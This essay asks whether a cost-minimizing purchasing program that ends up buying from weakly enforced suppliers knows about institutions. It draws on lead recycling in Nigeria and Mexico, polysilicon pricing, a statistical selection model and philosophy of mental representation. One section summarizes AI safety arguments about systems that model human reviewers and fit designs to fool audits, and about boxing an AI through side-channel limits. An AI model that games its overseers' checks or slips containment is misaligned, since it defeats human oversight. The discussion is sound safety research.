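# Does a cost minimizer that buys where the law is weakly enforced know about institutions?

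## The question and the three kinds of system it separates

A cost minimizer is a program that picks the cheapest option that meets a specification. Suppose an engineering firm uses one to design a cleaning process for metal parts, and the design calls for a solvent of a stated purity. Twenty suppliers offer it. Each month, the program rules out the suppliers whose product fails the purity requirement and orders from the cheapest of the rest. After a few years, someone at the firm reviews the orders and notices that nearly all of them went to plants that environmental and labor inspectors do not reach. Nobody told the program to look for such plants, and its instructions specify only the purity and the lowest cost.

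All twenty plants may operate under one statute, with the same limit on solvent in wastewater and the same rule on ventilation, but enforcement differs. Enforcement here means how likely it is that someone in a given place detects a breach and penalizes it. A province can have a strict statute and only two inspectors. An owner who expects a visit pays for water treatment, extraction fans and proper disposal, and tries to recover these compliance costs in the price. An owner who expects no visit can skip them and quote less. A low price is an imperfect sign of weak enforcement, because many plants are cheap for other reasons (cheap electricity, a newer reactor, a short haul to the port) and some owners obey laws that nobody checks. A program that takes the lowest of twenty quotes every month will still act on that sign, whether or not anything inside the program corresponds to an inspector.

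There are two obvious ways to read the order book. On the first, the program knows something about institutions. It has learned that some provinces have few inspectors and that goods from there cost less, and it buys there for that reason. On the second, it only uses the cheapness correlation, the statistical link between a low price and weak enforcement at the place of production. The pollution is the same either way, but the two readings raise different worries about what the program might do next. Only a program with a working grasp of inspection could in principle apply it elsewhere, for instance when choosing a shipping route or wording a customs form.

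### Three systems with one order book

The phrase "uses a correlation" covers two quite different programs. One of them contains no trace of the correlation, which exists only in the market the program buys from. The other has learned the correlation from data and stores it. That makes three kinds of system to tell apart, and the names for them here are working labels:

- A price reader receives the current quotes of the suppliers that meet the specification, with no other information about them, and returns the lowest.
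- A proxy learner receives past orders along with features of each supplier, such as origin, size and paperwork, and computes from those features which suppliers are likely to be cheap.
- An enforcement modeler receives records of prices and also of things like seizures and fines, and computes all of these as effects of how strictly each place enforces its rules.

A firm might want a proxy learner because collecting quotes takes time and the program has to draw up a shortlist first. The proxy learner may find that small plants with thin paperwork in a certain province tend to quote low prices. The paperwork may well be thin because no inspector ever asks for it, but the proxy learner only needs to know that thin paperwork and low quotes go together.

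The three kinds of system could place identical orders for years, so the firm cannot tell from its orders which one it has bought. Real purchasing software may also mix the types. A language model that handles procurement was probably trained on a good deal of text about customs law, but on a given day it may only find the smallest number in a column.

### What a correlation leaves open

The cheapness correlation is a statement about frequencies. Among the twenty suppliers, the cheap ones are more often beyond the inspectors' reach than the expensive ones, so someone who knows either a supplier's price or whether inspectors can reach it can guess the other.

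A causal model also describes which variables cause which, so we can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. In a simple version for the solvent market, enforcement raises owners' spending on compliance, which raises the price. Enforcement also leads to fines and seizures through a separate path.

Testing such a model requires an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If the labor ministry stations inspectors in the neglected province, owners there start paying for ventilation and raise their quotes. If the ministry instead subsidizes a well-inspected plant until its quote is the lowest of the twenty, the inspectors still come. Enforcement therefore affects price and not the reverse, a direction that can't be inferred from the correlation alone.

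Causal theorists mark the difference with a "do" operator. P(weak enforcement | low price) is the probability that a low-priced supplier operates under weak enforcement, and in this market it is high. P(weak enforcement | do(low price)) is the probability that a supplier operates under weak enforcement after someone has picked it at random and forced its price down. This equals the share of the twenty suppliers that operate under weak enforcement, because a forced price is not evidence about enforcement.

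The new inspectors also cause a distribution shift, a change in the conditions that produce the data, so that old regularities may no longer hold. Origin in the neglected province used to predict a low quote and now predicts it badly or not at all. Shifts can have other causes too. If a plant with very cheap hydroelectric power opens in a well-inspected province, the link between cheapness and weak enforcement loosens although no government has changed its enforcement. An enforcement modeler has a variable for what changed when the new inspectors arrived, but a proxy learner has only the features that used to go with cheapness and has to learn again from new orders.

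### Why AI researchers ask

The distinction matters in AI safety because some researchers propose domain-restricted AI, meaning systems with knowledge of a technical field but little or no knowledge of people and their institutions. They hope such a system could do valuable engineering while lacking the knowledge it would need to deceive or manipulate anyone.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made an early and careful case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. By "human models" they mean models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval, and models that imitate other parts of human thought and behavior. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes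 or no to a described outcome. They called for more work on advanced AI that does not use such models.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose engineers want a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They test it in isolation on invented city data, then on more outlandish data, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the system models human judgment, which is the only check available on the design. If it does, it may have fitted its output to that model, and the engineers should expect to be fooled where a design that looks good is easier to produce than one that is good. If the system has information about transit but none about the people who will review its work, a design that looks good to them is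 more likely to be good. In information theory terms, human modeling raises the mutual information between the output and the audit (how much one can infer about either from the other), which makes the audit less independent. They compare a student who learns the material with one who learns from past exam papers. As the second student's score rises, it becomes weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

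Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. When engineers repeatedly reject a flawed design, repair the system and run it again, they select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimize against the reviewers within every run.

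The audit argument applies only partly to the solvent buyer. A price reader has no representation of the firm's auditor, so if its orders come with clean certificates, it did not arrange this to please anyone. But its suppliers do have a model of the auditor. An owner who skips ventilation has good reason to keep the certificates clean, and a program that buys from the cheapest source is rather likely to buy from that owner. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with optimization against the auditor inside the AI system. In a market, people outside the system can do that optimization, and the system then selects among the results.

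Their second argument is that engineers may implement a sound design incorrectly, and the resulting behavior seems likely to be worse if it depends on information about people. In one small precedent, OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind its raters had instructions to score lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a psychological model of people would help a system work out which loopholes people might overlook, and they write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

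Several commenters disagreed. One brought up a data scientist in a police department who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can focus on those. The commenter asked whether anybody would stop the project because such a model is close to one that plans the perfect crime. The example applies directly to the enforcement modeler, which also estimates the chance that an offense has consequences, and I think it shows that the estimate alone is harmless enough.

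 The same estimate inside a program that saves money by acting on it would need a separate judgment.

Another commenter put the objection in terms of information. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and singling out the behavior people want takes many bits of information. A system that has those bits and interprets them correctly already understands people rather well. Keeping it ignorant therefore makes it less useful, and developers can accept that only if they coordinate worldwide or if one of them is far ahead of the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this, noting that it is hard to specify a useful task without reference to people and that even seemingly independent tasks reveal some information about the human motives behind them.

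Readers also disagreed about how far the leak goes. One held that practically every concept in use is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as the possible exception. Another answered that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that a standard only fundamental physics can pass is the wrong one. The first reader replied that if developers reduce the total amount of human modeling, what remains may be mostly implicit and harder to understand. That reply seems the most useful part of the exchange for the solvent case, because a proxy learner that has absorbed the effects of inspection under the heading of "thin paperwork" would be an example.

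### May a boxed AI know about the economy?

The argument reappeared in December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, and this time it touched on economic data. In *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, the pseudonymous Noosphere89 (2022) claimed that developers can run an AI system in an enclosure where it learns only what they feed it, without reducing its performance. The claim rests on *Side-channels*, a short post in which a researcher who writes as davidad set two conditions under which a task-specific AI could not learn particular facts about subjects such as human psychology or virology. First, the computation must be deterministic, with no access to clocks, networks or sources of randomness. Second, the training inputs must be just as likely in an alternate universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI and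 atoms obey the Bohr model, an early, superseded model of the atom. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet the second condition. Ordinary collections of web text fall far short of it, and davidad stressed that neither condition holds by default.

A commenter asked Noosphere89 to compare two teams, one whose AI understands people and their technology, economy and language, and one whose AI understands none of these. The commenter expected the first AI to be able to do many tasks that the second could not. Noosphere89 replied that human technology is a reasonably safe subject and that "we might be able to get away with the human economy," but that politics and social matters are likely too dangerous.

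The commenter found this contradictory, because the human economy depends on physics and on how people live. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and the clothing industry would look different if people lived underwater. Useful engineering also depends on the world outside the box. To work out how to make faster processors, an AI would have to know in detail how present factories work and which tools are easy to get. A fully general system would also be expected to buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Noosphere89 granted that this might be a big concern but thought it still worth testing how much a boxed system can do.

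Prices are a good test of the proposal because they look like technical data. The solvent buyer's spreadsheet lists the price next to the boiling point, and an engineer who wanted to keep human affairs out of the training data could easily leave both in. Read strictly, davidad's condition excludes the boiling point too, since different atoms would give a different one. But if our physics stayed the same and only the inhabitants changed, only the price would change, because it depends on wages, tariffs and whether an inspector visits. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have valued prices for condensing circumstances that no buyer could survey.

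The commenter was right that economic data carry traces of human institutions, but a system that uses the data does not necessarily recover those traces. A price reader can find the lowest of twenty prices without any account of where they came from. An enforcement modeler that also has a record of fines and seizures might recover a good deal about the institutions behind the same prices.

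## How weak enforcement lowers a price and how choosing the lowest price selects for it

A buyer that compares only prices can favor weakly enforced places only if weak enforcement affects those prices. The solvent plant example assumed that it does. We can check this assumption in real markets. Recycled lead is a well-documented case, although there the saving from weak enforcement did not lead to a lower selling price.

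### Recycled lead from Ogijo

At least seven plants in and around Ogijo, a town near Lagos in Nigeria, melt down dead car batteries and sell the lead. Factories recycle more lead there than anywhere else in Africa. *Recycling lead for U.S. car batteries is poisoning people* (2025), an investigation by the health newsroom The Examination with The New York Times, shows that some of the lead ends up in American cars.

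The Examination's *How we linked the auto industry to lead poisoning in Nigeria* (2025) describes tests that its reporters commissioned because the Nigerian government had never run a comprehensive lead-testing program in the town. SRADev, a Nigerian research nonprofit, recruited 70 volunteers who lived near the factories or worked in them, and doctors and nurses drew their blood in June 2025 as a regional health official observed. Seven in ten had at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level at which the World Health Organization recommends action. Every factory worker tested had harmful levels, and so did 8 of the 14 children, with readings as high as 28.5. The soil at one school contained more than 1,900 parts per million of lead, compared with 95 at a preschool near a recycling plant in Vernon, California, where officials spoke of an environmental disaster.

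People volunteered for the tests, so we can't infer from "seven in ten" how many of the 20,000 people living within a mile of the factories have lead poisoning. The tests are better evidence of where the lead came from. Old paint and pipes also poison people, so SRADev gave out nasal filters to detect lead in the air and tested a handful of people who lived away from the factories. Those people had practically no lead in their blood.

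*Lead-Acid Battery Recycling in Selected African Settings* (Manhart and Adjei, 2026) describes the rules in Nigeria, Ghana and Tanzania, based on years of visiting plants with the regulators. All three countries have emission limits, environmental permits and agencies that can inspect a plant at any time, order repairs, impose fines or close it. But the agencies have little money for inspections. Their inspectors can often see that something is wrong without being able to specify the technical change that would fix it, and plant managers argue against sanctions by pointing to jobs and foreign investment. In September 2025 Nigerian officials closed five smelters, citing missing pollution controls and missing blood tests for staff, but the smelters were running again within days. True Metals, one of the largest, signed an agreement that gives it two to three years to move to cleaner technology.

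Private audits did little to make up for weak enforcement. Trafigura, a trading company that shipped lead to the United States from True Metals and six other Nigerian smelters, hires contractors to audit its suppliers. A True Metals worker told the reporters that the plant knew the audit dates in advance, sent most workers home, gave the rest new overalls and goggles, and coached them on what to answer. A consultant, a smelter owner and a former Trafigura trader said that plants then carry out the cheap recommendations and skip the expensive ones. All four spoke anonymously. Trafigura replied that advance notice is standard practice and that it drops suppliers who consistently fail to improve.

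Manhart and Adjei found physical evidence of the same behavior at other plants. Some fume extraction systems were too weak to work, and most of the water treatment units were not running during visits. They suspect that owners installed much of this equipment to satisfy auditors. If so, a purchasing program that checked whether suppliers had the right equipment would approve these plants.

The battery makers relied on the brokers. East Penn Manufacturing, the second-largest maker of car batteries in the United States, got "under 5%" of its lead from Nigeria. Its executive chairman said the company had paid little attention to where its lead came from until the reporters asked. It then stopped buying Nigerian lead. The largest maker, Clarios, says it does not buy from West Africa. To link factories to buyers, the reporters had to write down container numbers outside the smelters and match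 them with carriers' websites and customs records.

Buyers could have had better information about how lead was made. The Examination's *The auto industry was warned* (2025) recounts how a lawyer pitched a certification scheme for clean lead to Ford in 2005, which collapsed when carmakers and battery retailers declined to join. In 2012 an official responsible for the US government's vehicles asked a standards body to take up battery recycling. Of the 98 people eligible to vote on forming a committee, 80 represented battery makers, 50 of them from a single company, and the proposal failed. Lead therefore kept reaching buyers with a price and a purity but usually no reliable mark of how it was made, and many human buyers had no more information than a price reader does.

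### The saving went into the bid for scrap

Experts who visited Green Recycling Industries, a plant near Ogijo, in 2024 praised its pollution controls and its machinery for breaking batteries safely, and judged it far better than any other plant in Nigeria. It closed in 2025 because it could not get enough dead batteries. "It's a bad investment unless you're dirty," its general manager said.

Manhart and Adjei's figures show how this happens. Recyclers that sell refined lead on the international market all get about the same price, which follows the London Metal Exchange. They buy their batteries from informal collectors, who compare offers and usually sell to the highest bidder. In September 2024 the only high-standard recycler in Nigeria reported that it could pay at most 50% of the lead price per metric ton of batteries. Its low-standard competitors could pay 58%. With lead at $2,000 a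 ton, the high-standard recycler could pay at most $1,000 per ton of batteries, while its competitors could pay $1,160.

| Per metric ton of dead batteries | High-standard plant | Low-standard plants |
|---|---|---|
| Refined lead recovered | 0.644 tons | 0.618 tons |
| Value of that lead | $1,287 | $1,235 |
| Highest possible bid for the batteries | $1,000 | $1,160 |
| Left for processing, shipping and profit | $287 | $75 |

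The low-standard plants spend $212 less on everything after the purchase. They lose $52 of that because they recover less lead, so they can add the remaining $160 to their bid. Manhart and Adjei call the calculation indicative. They worked backward from the bids to the costs, so the last row is a remainder that includes profit, and the high-standard column rests on one plant's report. They also separately estimate that a medium-sized clean plant costs $13.5 million to $27.5 million to build, compared with $3 million to $8 million for a dirty one.

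In the solvent example, an owner who skipped ventilation passed the saving on to the customer. In Ogijo, the saving went to the scrap collectors rather than the customer. To match the rival bid of $1,160, the clean plant would have needed to sell lead at about $2,250 a ton when everyone else was selling at about $2,000. The plant closed without offering lead at that price, so no buyer had to turn it down.

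Weak enforcement can therefore lower one supplier's quote relative to another's, which is the cheapness correlation introduced earlier, and it can also determine which suppliers are left to quote. A buyer comparing only prices from several Nigerian smelters would have found little difference between clean and dirty lead, so choosing the lowest price would have done little to favor dirty lead. It would have bought dirty lead anyway, because nearly all the lead available was dirty. So would a conscientious human buyer who picked a Nigerian smelter at random.

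The case is weaker evidence about selection by price. The investigation attributes the turn to foreign lead to tighter American rules, which made domestic lead hard to find, and East Penn's executives said that shortages had forced them to use brokers. Neither account shows that Nigerian lead sold at a discount. A case where someone changed compliance costs on only one side of a border can help show whether differences in those costs move production.

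### Battery recycling moves to Mexico

In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted concentration of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, used this change to test the "pollution haven" hypothesis, the idea that strict rules in rich countries push polluting production into poorer countries with weaker rules. There had been little evidence of such moves, and the World Bank wrote in its 2020 World Development Report that strict standards had not led to large relocations.

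Tanaka and colleagues followed the change along the whole chain. They first checked whether the new standard had an effect in the United States. They compared air monitors near plants that exceeded the new limit with monitors near plants that already met it. The standard lowered lead concentrations near the plants that exceeded the limit by 0.242 micrograms, from an average of 0.549. Most of the plants that had to change were battery recyclers.

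Exports of used batteries from the United States to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dates the break in the series to between May and August 2009. In Mexico, value added at battery-recycling plants grew by 62% from 2003 to 2008 and by 243% in the following five years. Over the same two periods, other industries in the same broad sector grew by 78% and then shrank by 2%, so a general boom in metals does not explain the jump.

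To measure the last step, the effect on newborns, Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. After the US change, the share of babies under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2.0 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. In private and other public hospitals they found no significant effect.

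Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the only measure of a baby's exposure is distance from a plant, and the production figures come from a census held every five years. A second US rule, which took effect in 2012, may have added to the later increase. Even so, the sharp break in 2009 and the agreement between separate data sets make this much stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of clean and dirty countries at one moment. It comes close to an intervention in the sense introduced earlier, since regulators changed the cost of compliance in one country but not in the other.

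The two countries differed in what the law allowed, which affects how far the result carries over to a purchasing program. The Mexican limit was ten times as high on paper, so the study provides less evidence about enforcement. A strict limit that nobody checks costs a plant owner about as little as a loose one, but a program that compared only the statutes of two places would catch the Mexican case and miss the Nigerian one.

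Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new standard would cost 14 US plants a combined $9.6 million a year. Spread over the 1.1 million tons of lead that US battery recyclers produced in 2007, that is less than $10 a ton, which an average plant could probably have absorbed. But upgrades can cost older plants much more, and only 10 of the 15 US recycling plants from 2007 were still operating at the end of 2014. A small average difference in compliance cost may be enough to move production when the difference is large for some plants and the goods are easy to ship. Tanaka and colleagues warn that battery recycling may be unusual in this respect, because pollution control is expensive and both the scrap and the finished lead are easy to ship. For industries that are harder to move, such as cement or power generation, a cost minimizer might find a much weaker link between price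 and enforcement, or none.

### Cheap for other reasons

Owners can also sell cheaply without breaking any rule, and sometimes the same place has both legitimate and illegitimate reasons for a low price. These are hardest to separate for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make solar cells and chips. In one week of March 2026, a kilogram cost $6.71 in China and $18.94 elsewhere, according to pv magazine's *China polysilicon prices fall over 13% year-to-date as below-cost selling persists* (2026). About 35% of the world's supply comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes, UN investigators, academics and journalists have presented evidence of forced labor. Forced labor almost certainly doesn't explain the whole price gap, though a buyer who knew only these facts might think it did.

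Cheap electricity is a large part of why polysilicon from Xinjiang costs less. Electricity makes up more than 40% of the cost of producing polysilicon in China, and government support keeps electricity cheap in Xinjiang, according to *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material* (2025) by ITIF, a US think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Confronting the Solar Manufacturing Industry's Human Rights Problem* documents the abuses in Xinjiang, but credits most of the fall in the cost of solar power to better technology and large modern factories, with help from subsidies and cheap land.

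Overproduction also lowered the price of polysilicon. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025) reports that after a shortage drove the price to $39 a kilogram in 2022, Chinese firms expanded their capacity to about 3.25 million metric tons by the end of 2024. The price then fell below $4.50, which PV Tech's *Chinese firms account for nine of the top ten polysilicon manufacturers* describes as less than most producers' cash cost. The glut persisted into 2026. In January, China's industry association put the average full cost at about 54 yuan a kilogram, while some firms were selling at 43 to 45. A firm that sells below its own cost is cutting its price by more than it saved on wages or waste treatment.

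Most of the movement in the Chinese polysilicon price probably doesn't reflect changes in enforcement, because stocks and expectations about plant closures can change within months, while labor inspection across a whole region rarely does. pv magazine India's *China polysilicon prices climb 50.7% from July low despite growing inventories* (2025) reports that the price in September 2025 was 50.7% above its July low, at a time when producers and officials were discussing buying up and closing old plants. By mid-January 2026 the price was $7.66. It was down to $4.75 in early July, according to *China polysilicon prices fall as output rebounds, oversupply persists* (2026), and back up to $5.98 in late November, according to *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026).

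*Global polysilicon prices hold steady as China price gains meet buyer resistance* (2026) reports that the price outside China barely moved, from $18.73 in January to $19.31 at the end of September. That price is high partly because some buyers expect US trade rules to tighten and pay extra for material with a secure and compliant supply chain, according to pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026). Part of the gap is therefore a premium for compliant supply, which would exist even if no Chinese producer had saved anything on compliance. The price signal for US importers will change again on December 4, 2026, when a minimum import price of $21 a kilogram takes effect, according to Mondaq's *Polysilicon And Derivatives In The Bullseye For Major New Tariffs* (2026).

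Even so, the low price is partly a result of weak enforcement. Climate Rights International (2025) cites Sheffield Hallam University research concluding that the authorities put the industry in Xinjiang for its cheap coal, its unenforced environmental rules and the difficulty of scrutinizing supply chains there. The cheap coal is a legitimate advantage and the other two are not, but nobody can tell from the price how much each contributes. Nobody can even tell from the price which region the polysilicon came from. China made 93.5% of the world's polysilicon in 2024, so well over half of Chinese output must come from outside Xinjiang.

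Weak institutions can also make a supplier more expensive. An owner who pays officials to stay away has replaced one cost with another, and a permit that takes a year ties up capital. In the lead trade, Manhart and Adjei report that authorities license new recyclers without regard to how many batteries there are, so Nigeria has ten industrial plants while Germany, which uses far more lead, has four. Each Nigerian plant gets a small share of the scrap and cannot reach an efficient size. Enforcement can also be sudden. Channels Television's *Ogun Begins Health Audit, Tests 500 Residents Over Alleged Lead Poisoning* reports that officials in Ogun State, where Ogijo lies, sealed seven recycling plants in November 2025 and later suspended exports of lead ingots. A buyer who had counted on those plants had to find lead elsewhere at short notice.

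The search may well lead to a similar place. In The Examination's *Nigeria closes factories linked to U.S. auto industry amid lead poisoning inquiry* (2025), experts predict that without common standards buyers will move from one unsafe recycler to the next. Trade data in the article show that Ivory Coast began shipping lead to Baltimore that year.

### The cheapest of twenty

A simple model shows how strongly a rule of buying the cheapest can select for weak enforcement when enforcement is only one influence on price among many. Let E be the strength of enforcement where a supplier operates, in standard deviations from the average, so that E = −1 means one standard deviation weaker than average. Suppose E follows a normal distribution and

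price = 100 + 6E + noise,

where the noise is also normal, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, and is independent of E. Each standard deviation of stricter enforcement adds 6 to the price. The noise stands for everything else, such as electricity, wages, scale, subsidies and gluts.

The variance of the price is 6² + 8² = 100, so its standard deviation is 10, and the correlation between price and enforcement is 6/10 = 0.6. Suppose a program collects quotes from twenty suppliers and takes the lowest. The lowest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest quote averages about 81.3, which is 18.7 below the average price.

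The covariance of price and enforcement (6) divided by the variance of price (100) is 0.06, so each unit by which a quote falls below 100 lowers the best estimate of E by 0.06, and 18.7 units lower it by 1.12. The program's supplier therefore operates, on average, under enforcement 1.12 standard deviations weaker than normal. Individual winners vary, and some are well-inspected plants with very cheap power, but the winner's enforcement is below average about nine times in ten, compared with five times in ten for a supplier drawn at random.

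The program reaches nine in ten without a variable for enforcement. It only picks the lowest of twenty prices, and weak enforcement has already lowered some of them.

In this model, weak enforcement accounts for 36% of the saving. Enforcement that is 1.12 standard deviations weaker lowers the price by 6 × 1.12, or about 6.7, out of an average advantage of 18.7. The other 12.0 comes from the noise. (The share equals the square of the correlation, and the number of suppliers does not affect it.) Nearly two thirds of the saving therefore has other causes, which an auditor could easily miss after finding that nine out of ten purchases came from weakly enforced places.

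How strongly choosing the lowest price selects for weak enforcement depends on the coefficient of E, which is a fact about the market. The table varies only this coefficient and keeps the noise and the twenty suppliers fixed.

| Effect of one standard deviation of enforcement on price | Correlation | Average enforcement at the cheapest supplier | How often it is below average | Share of the price advantage due to enforcement |
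|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.60 | −1.12 | about 90% | 36% |
| +3 | 0.35 | −0.66 | about 75% | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| −6 | −0.60 | +1.12 | about 10% | 36% |

At a coefficient of 0, the program buys from weakly enforced places no more often than chance. A coefficient of −6 would describe a market where bribes, delays and closures cost owners more than compliance does, and there the same program would buy mostly from well-inspected plants. Neither buying pattern is evidence that the program respects the law or holds it in contempt.

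Comparing more quotes also leads a buyer to places with weaker enforcement. With a coefficient of 6, a clerk who phones five suppliers and takes the cheapest buys where enforcement is 0.70 standard deviations below average. A program that takes the cheapest of a hundred quotes buys where it is 1.50 below. Software that only makes offers easier to compare can therefore shift a firm's purchases toward weakly enforced places, although it contains no more information about institutions than the clerk's list of quotes.

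Real markets depart from the model in ways that change these figures. In polysilicon, for example, the noise isn't independent of enforcement, because Xinjiang has both cheap coal and unenforced rules. Suppose that only 3 of the 6 points in the formula come from enforcement, and the other 3 come from energy that is cheaper where enforcement is weaker. The correlation is still 0.6, but enforcement now causes only 18% of the price advantage. The cheapest supplier is still below average in enforcement nine times in ten, because choosing by price selects on the correlation, whatever produces it.

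Gluts violate the assumption that the noise is normally distributed. If overproduction occasionally causes much deeper discounts than lax inspection can, the lowest quote will usually come from an overstocked firm, and the enforcement it faces will be closer to average than the model predicts.

The nine-in-ten figure describes many separate markets with twenty suppliers each. But if one firm buys from the same twenty plants every month, and one plant is always cheapest because it sits next to a dam, sixty orders to that plant are hardly more informative than one. An auditor who counts them as sixty separate choices will think the evidence for a pattern is much stronger than it is.

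The lead trade departs furthest from the model because weak enforcement had already changed the list of suppliers. Suppose that every plant with above-average enforcement has closed, as Green Recycling did, and that the twenty quotes come from the remaining plants. A buyer who chose at random would now get enforcement 0.80 standard deviations below the original average, and one who took the cheapest quote would get about 1.4 below. The closures therefore account for more than half of the shift. Correcting each quote for the compliance costs that the plant avoided would change the ranking of the twenty quotes, but it would not restore offers from the closed plants.

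## What would count as knowing about institutions

The program in the model above bought from plants with weak enforcement nine times in ten just by comparing twenty numbers. Whether it knew anything about enforcement depends on what knowing requires. Economists, philosophers and courts have offered several standards, but most lead to an implausible conclusion about at least one of the price reader, the proxy learner and the enforcement modeler.

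### Using less tin without knowing why

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) imagines that tin has become scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. The users of tin see a higher price and use less. They don't need to know which happened, and Hayek calls it "very significant that it does not matter." He compares producers who follow prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

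Like the tin users, a price reader changes its orders in response to something that happened far away. This might suggest that knowledge of the event must be somewhere, and there are three places to look for it.

The buyer is the least promising candidate for knowing about institutions. Hayek stresses how little each market participant needs to know, and a manufacturer who switches from tin to aluminum because tin's price rose has not thereby learned that a mine closed.

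The price depends on the cause, but nobody can infer the cause from the price. In the earlier model, a quote of 88 can come from very weak enforcement or very cheap power.

The remaining possibility is that the market knows about institutions. Hayek thinks that knowledge of circumstances exists only in pieces scattered among people, and that the whole works as one market because their limited views overlap. Each solvent maker knows when an inspector last visited, and the ministry knows how many inspectors it employs. The resulting orders are somewhat like those a single buyer would place if it knew all this. But the purchasing program can't use that knowledge for anything else. If it needed the date of the next inspection, it couldn't get it from the market, because the owner who knows the date has passed on only a quote.

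The two cases also differ. When tin is scarce, buyers have reason to use less of it, whatever caused the scarcity. But the reason a solvent is cheap is irrelevant to the order only if the buyer cares about nothing except cost. That is true of the cost minimizer, but probably not of the person at the firm who reviewed the orders. Hayek's argument explains how a buyer can respond well to prices without knowing what caused them, but it gives no reason to think that the buyer knows more than it appears to.

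### Carrying information

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge in terms of information. His later theory relies on a strict definition of indication, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. An event indicates a state of affairs if, given the event and certain background conditions, the probability of that state of affairs is one. In one of his examples, a doorbell rings only when someone presses it, so the ringing indicates a person at the door. The ringing would no longer indicate this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started to ring them.

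On this definition, a low price does not indicate weak enforcement, because a well-inspected plant with cheap hydroelectric power can also offer one. The enforcement modeler fails too, since fines and seizures are also imperfect evidence of how strictly a province enforces its rules. The definition even implies that a labor ministry's own statisticians have no information about enforcement, so it is too strict for this purpose.

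The obvious remedy is to accept less than certainty and measure the mutual information between price and enforcement. For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. With the correlation of 0.6 from the earlier model, a single price quote provides about 0.32 bits of information about enforcement, roughly a third of the one bit needed to learn the result of a fair coin toss.

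The standard is now too generous, because all three systems meet it, and so does an unused printout of the spreadsheet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper on language models, lists some standard examples: smoke carries information about fire, mumps about measles, and a thermometer about temperature. Nobody concludes that the thermometer knows about heat. Carrying information may be necessary for knowing about enforcement, but it can't be sufficient.

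### What the frog's eye is for

Dretske's later theory adds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. It has that function because selection or learning recruited it to indicate that thing and to cause some movement. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. Smoke without a fire isn't an error, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

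The theory gives a sensible result for the price reader. A programmer wrote an instruction to compare quotes, so the numbers in the column represent quotes and nothing else. The proxy learner is a harder case. Suppose training has produced an internal score that rises when a supplier is small and its paperwork is thin, because such suppliers tended to quote low prices. The score might represent thin paperwork, a low price or weak enforcement.

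Philosophers have argued over the same problem in frogs for decades. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural habitat it mostly catches flies. The dispute is over whether the state in its visual system represents flies or dark specks. Jerry Fodor objected that if the two always occur together, snapping at one is exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other, so natural selection can't determine which one the state represents. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Karen Neander pointed out that this reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties played a causal part. The frog got fed by catching flies, and it caught them by detecting dark specks.

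Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents from the system that uses it. A frog's prey-catching system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped, so on her account the state that triggers the snap represents frog food. Neander starts from the system that produces the state, which here is the frog's eye. The eye does not respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favored it for doing so, and she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

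In the purchasing case, thin paperwork corresponds to the dark speck and a low quote to the fly. Weak enforcement is a more distant cause, like the stagnant water where flies breed. On Millikan's approach, the score represents low quotes, because orders based on it saved money only when the quote was low. An order from a plant with thin paperwork and cheap power saved just as much even if the plant had plenty of inspectors. On Neander's approach, the score represents the features the program receives, so neither approach makes it a representation of enforcement.

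One difference from the frog complicates this. A fly's nutritional value does not make it dark, but weak enforcement does make paperwork thin, so the score responds to enforcement indirectly. Neander has a rule for such chains. If selection favored responding to a nearer link as a means of responding to a farther one, the state represents the farther one. Training kept the response to thin paperwork as a means of finding low quotes, and would have kept it if a tax exemption for small firms had produced the same pattern. Enforcement therefore still doesn't qualify. (Neander proposed the rule for simple perceptual systems, so applying it to purchasing software is a stretch.)

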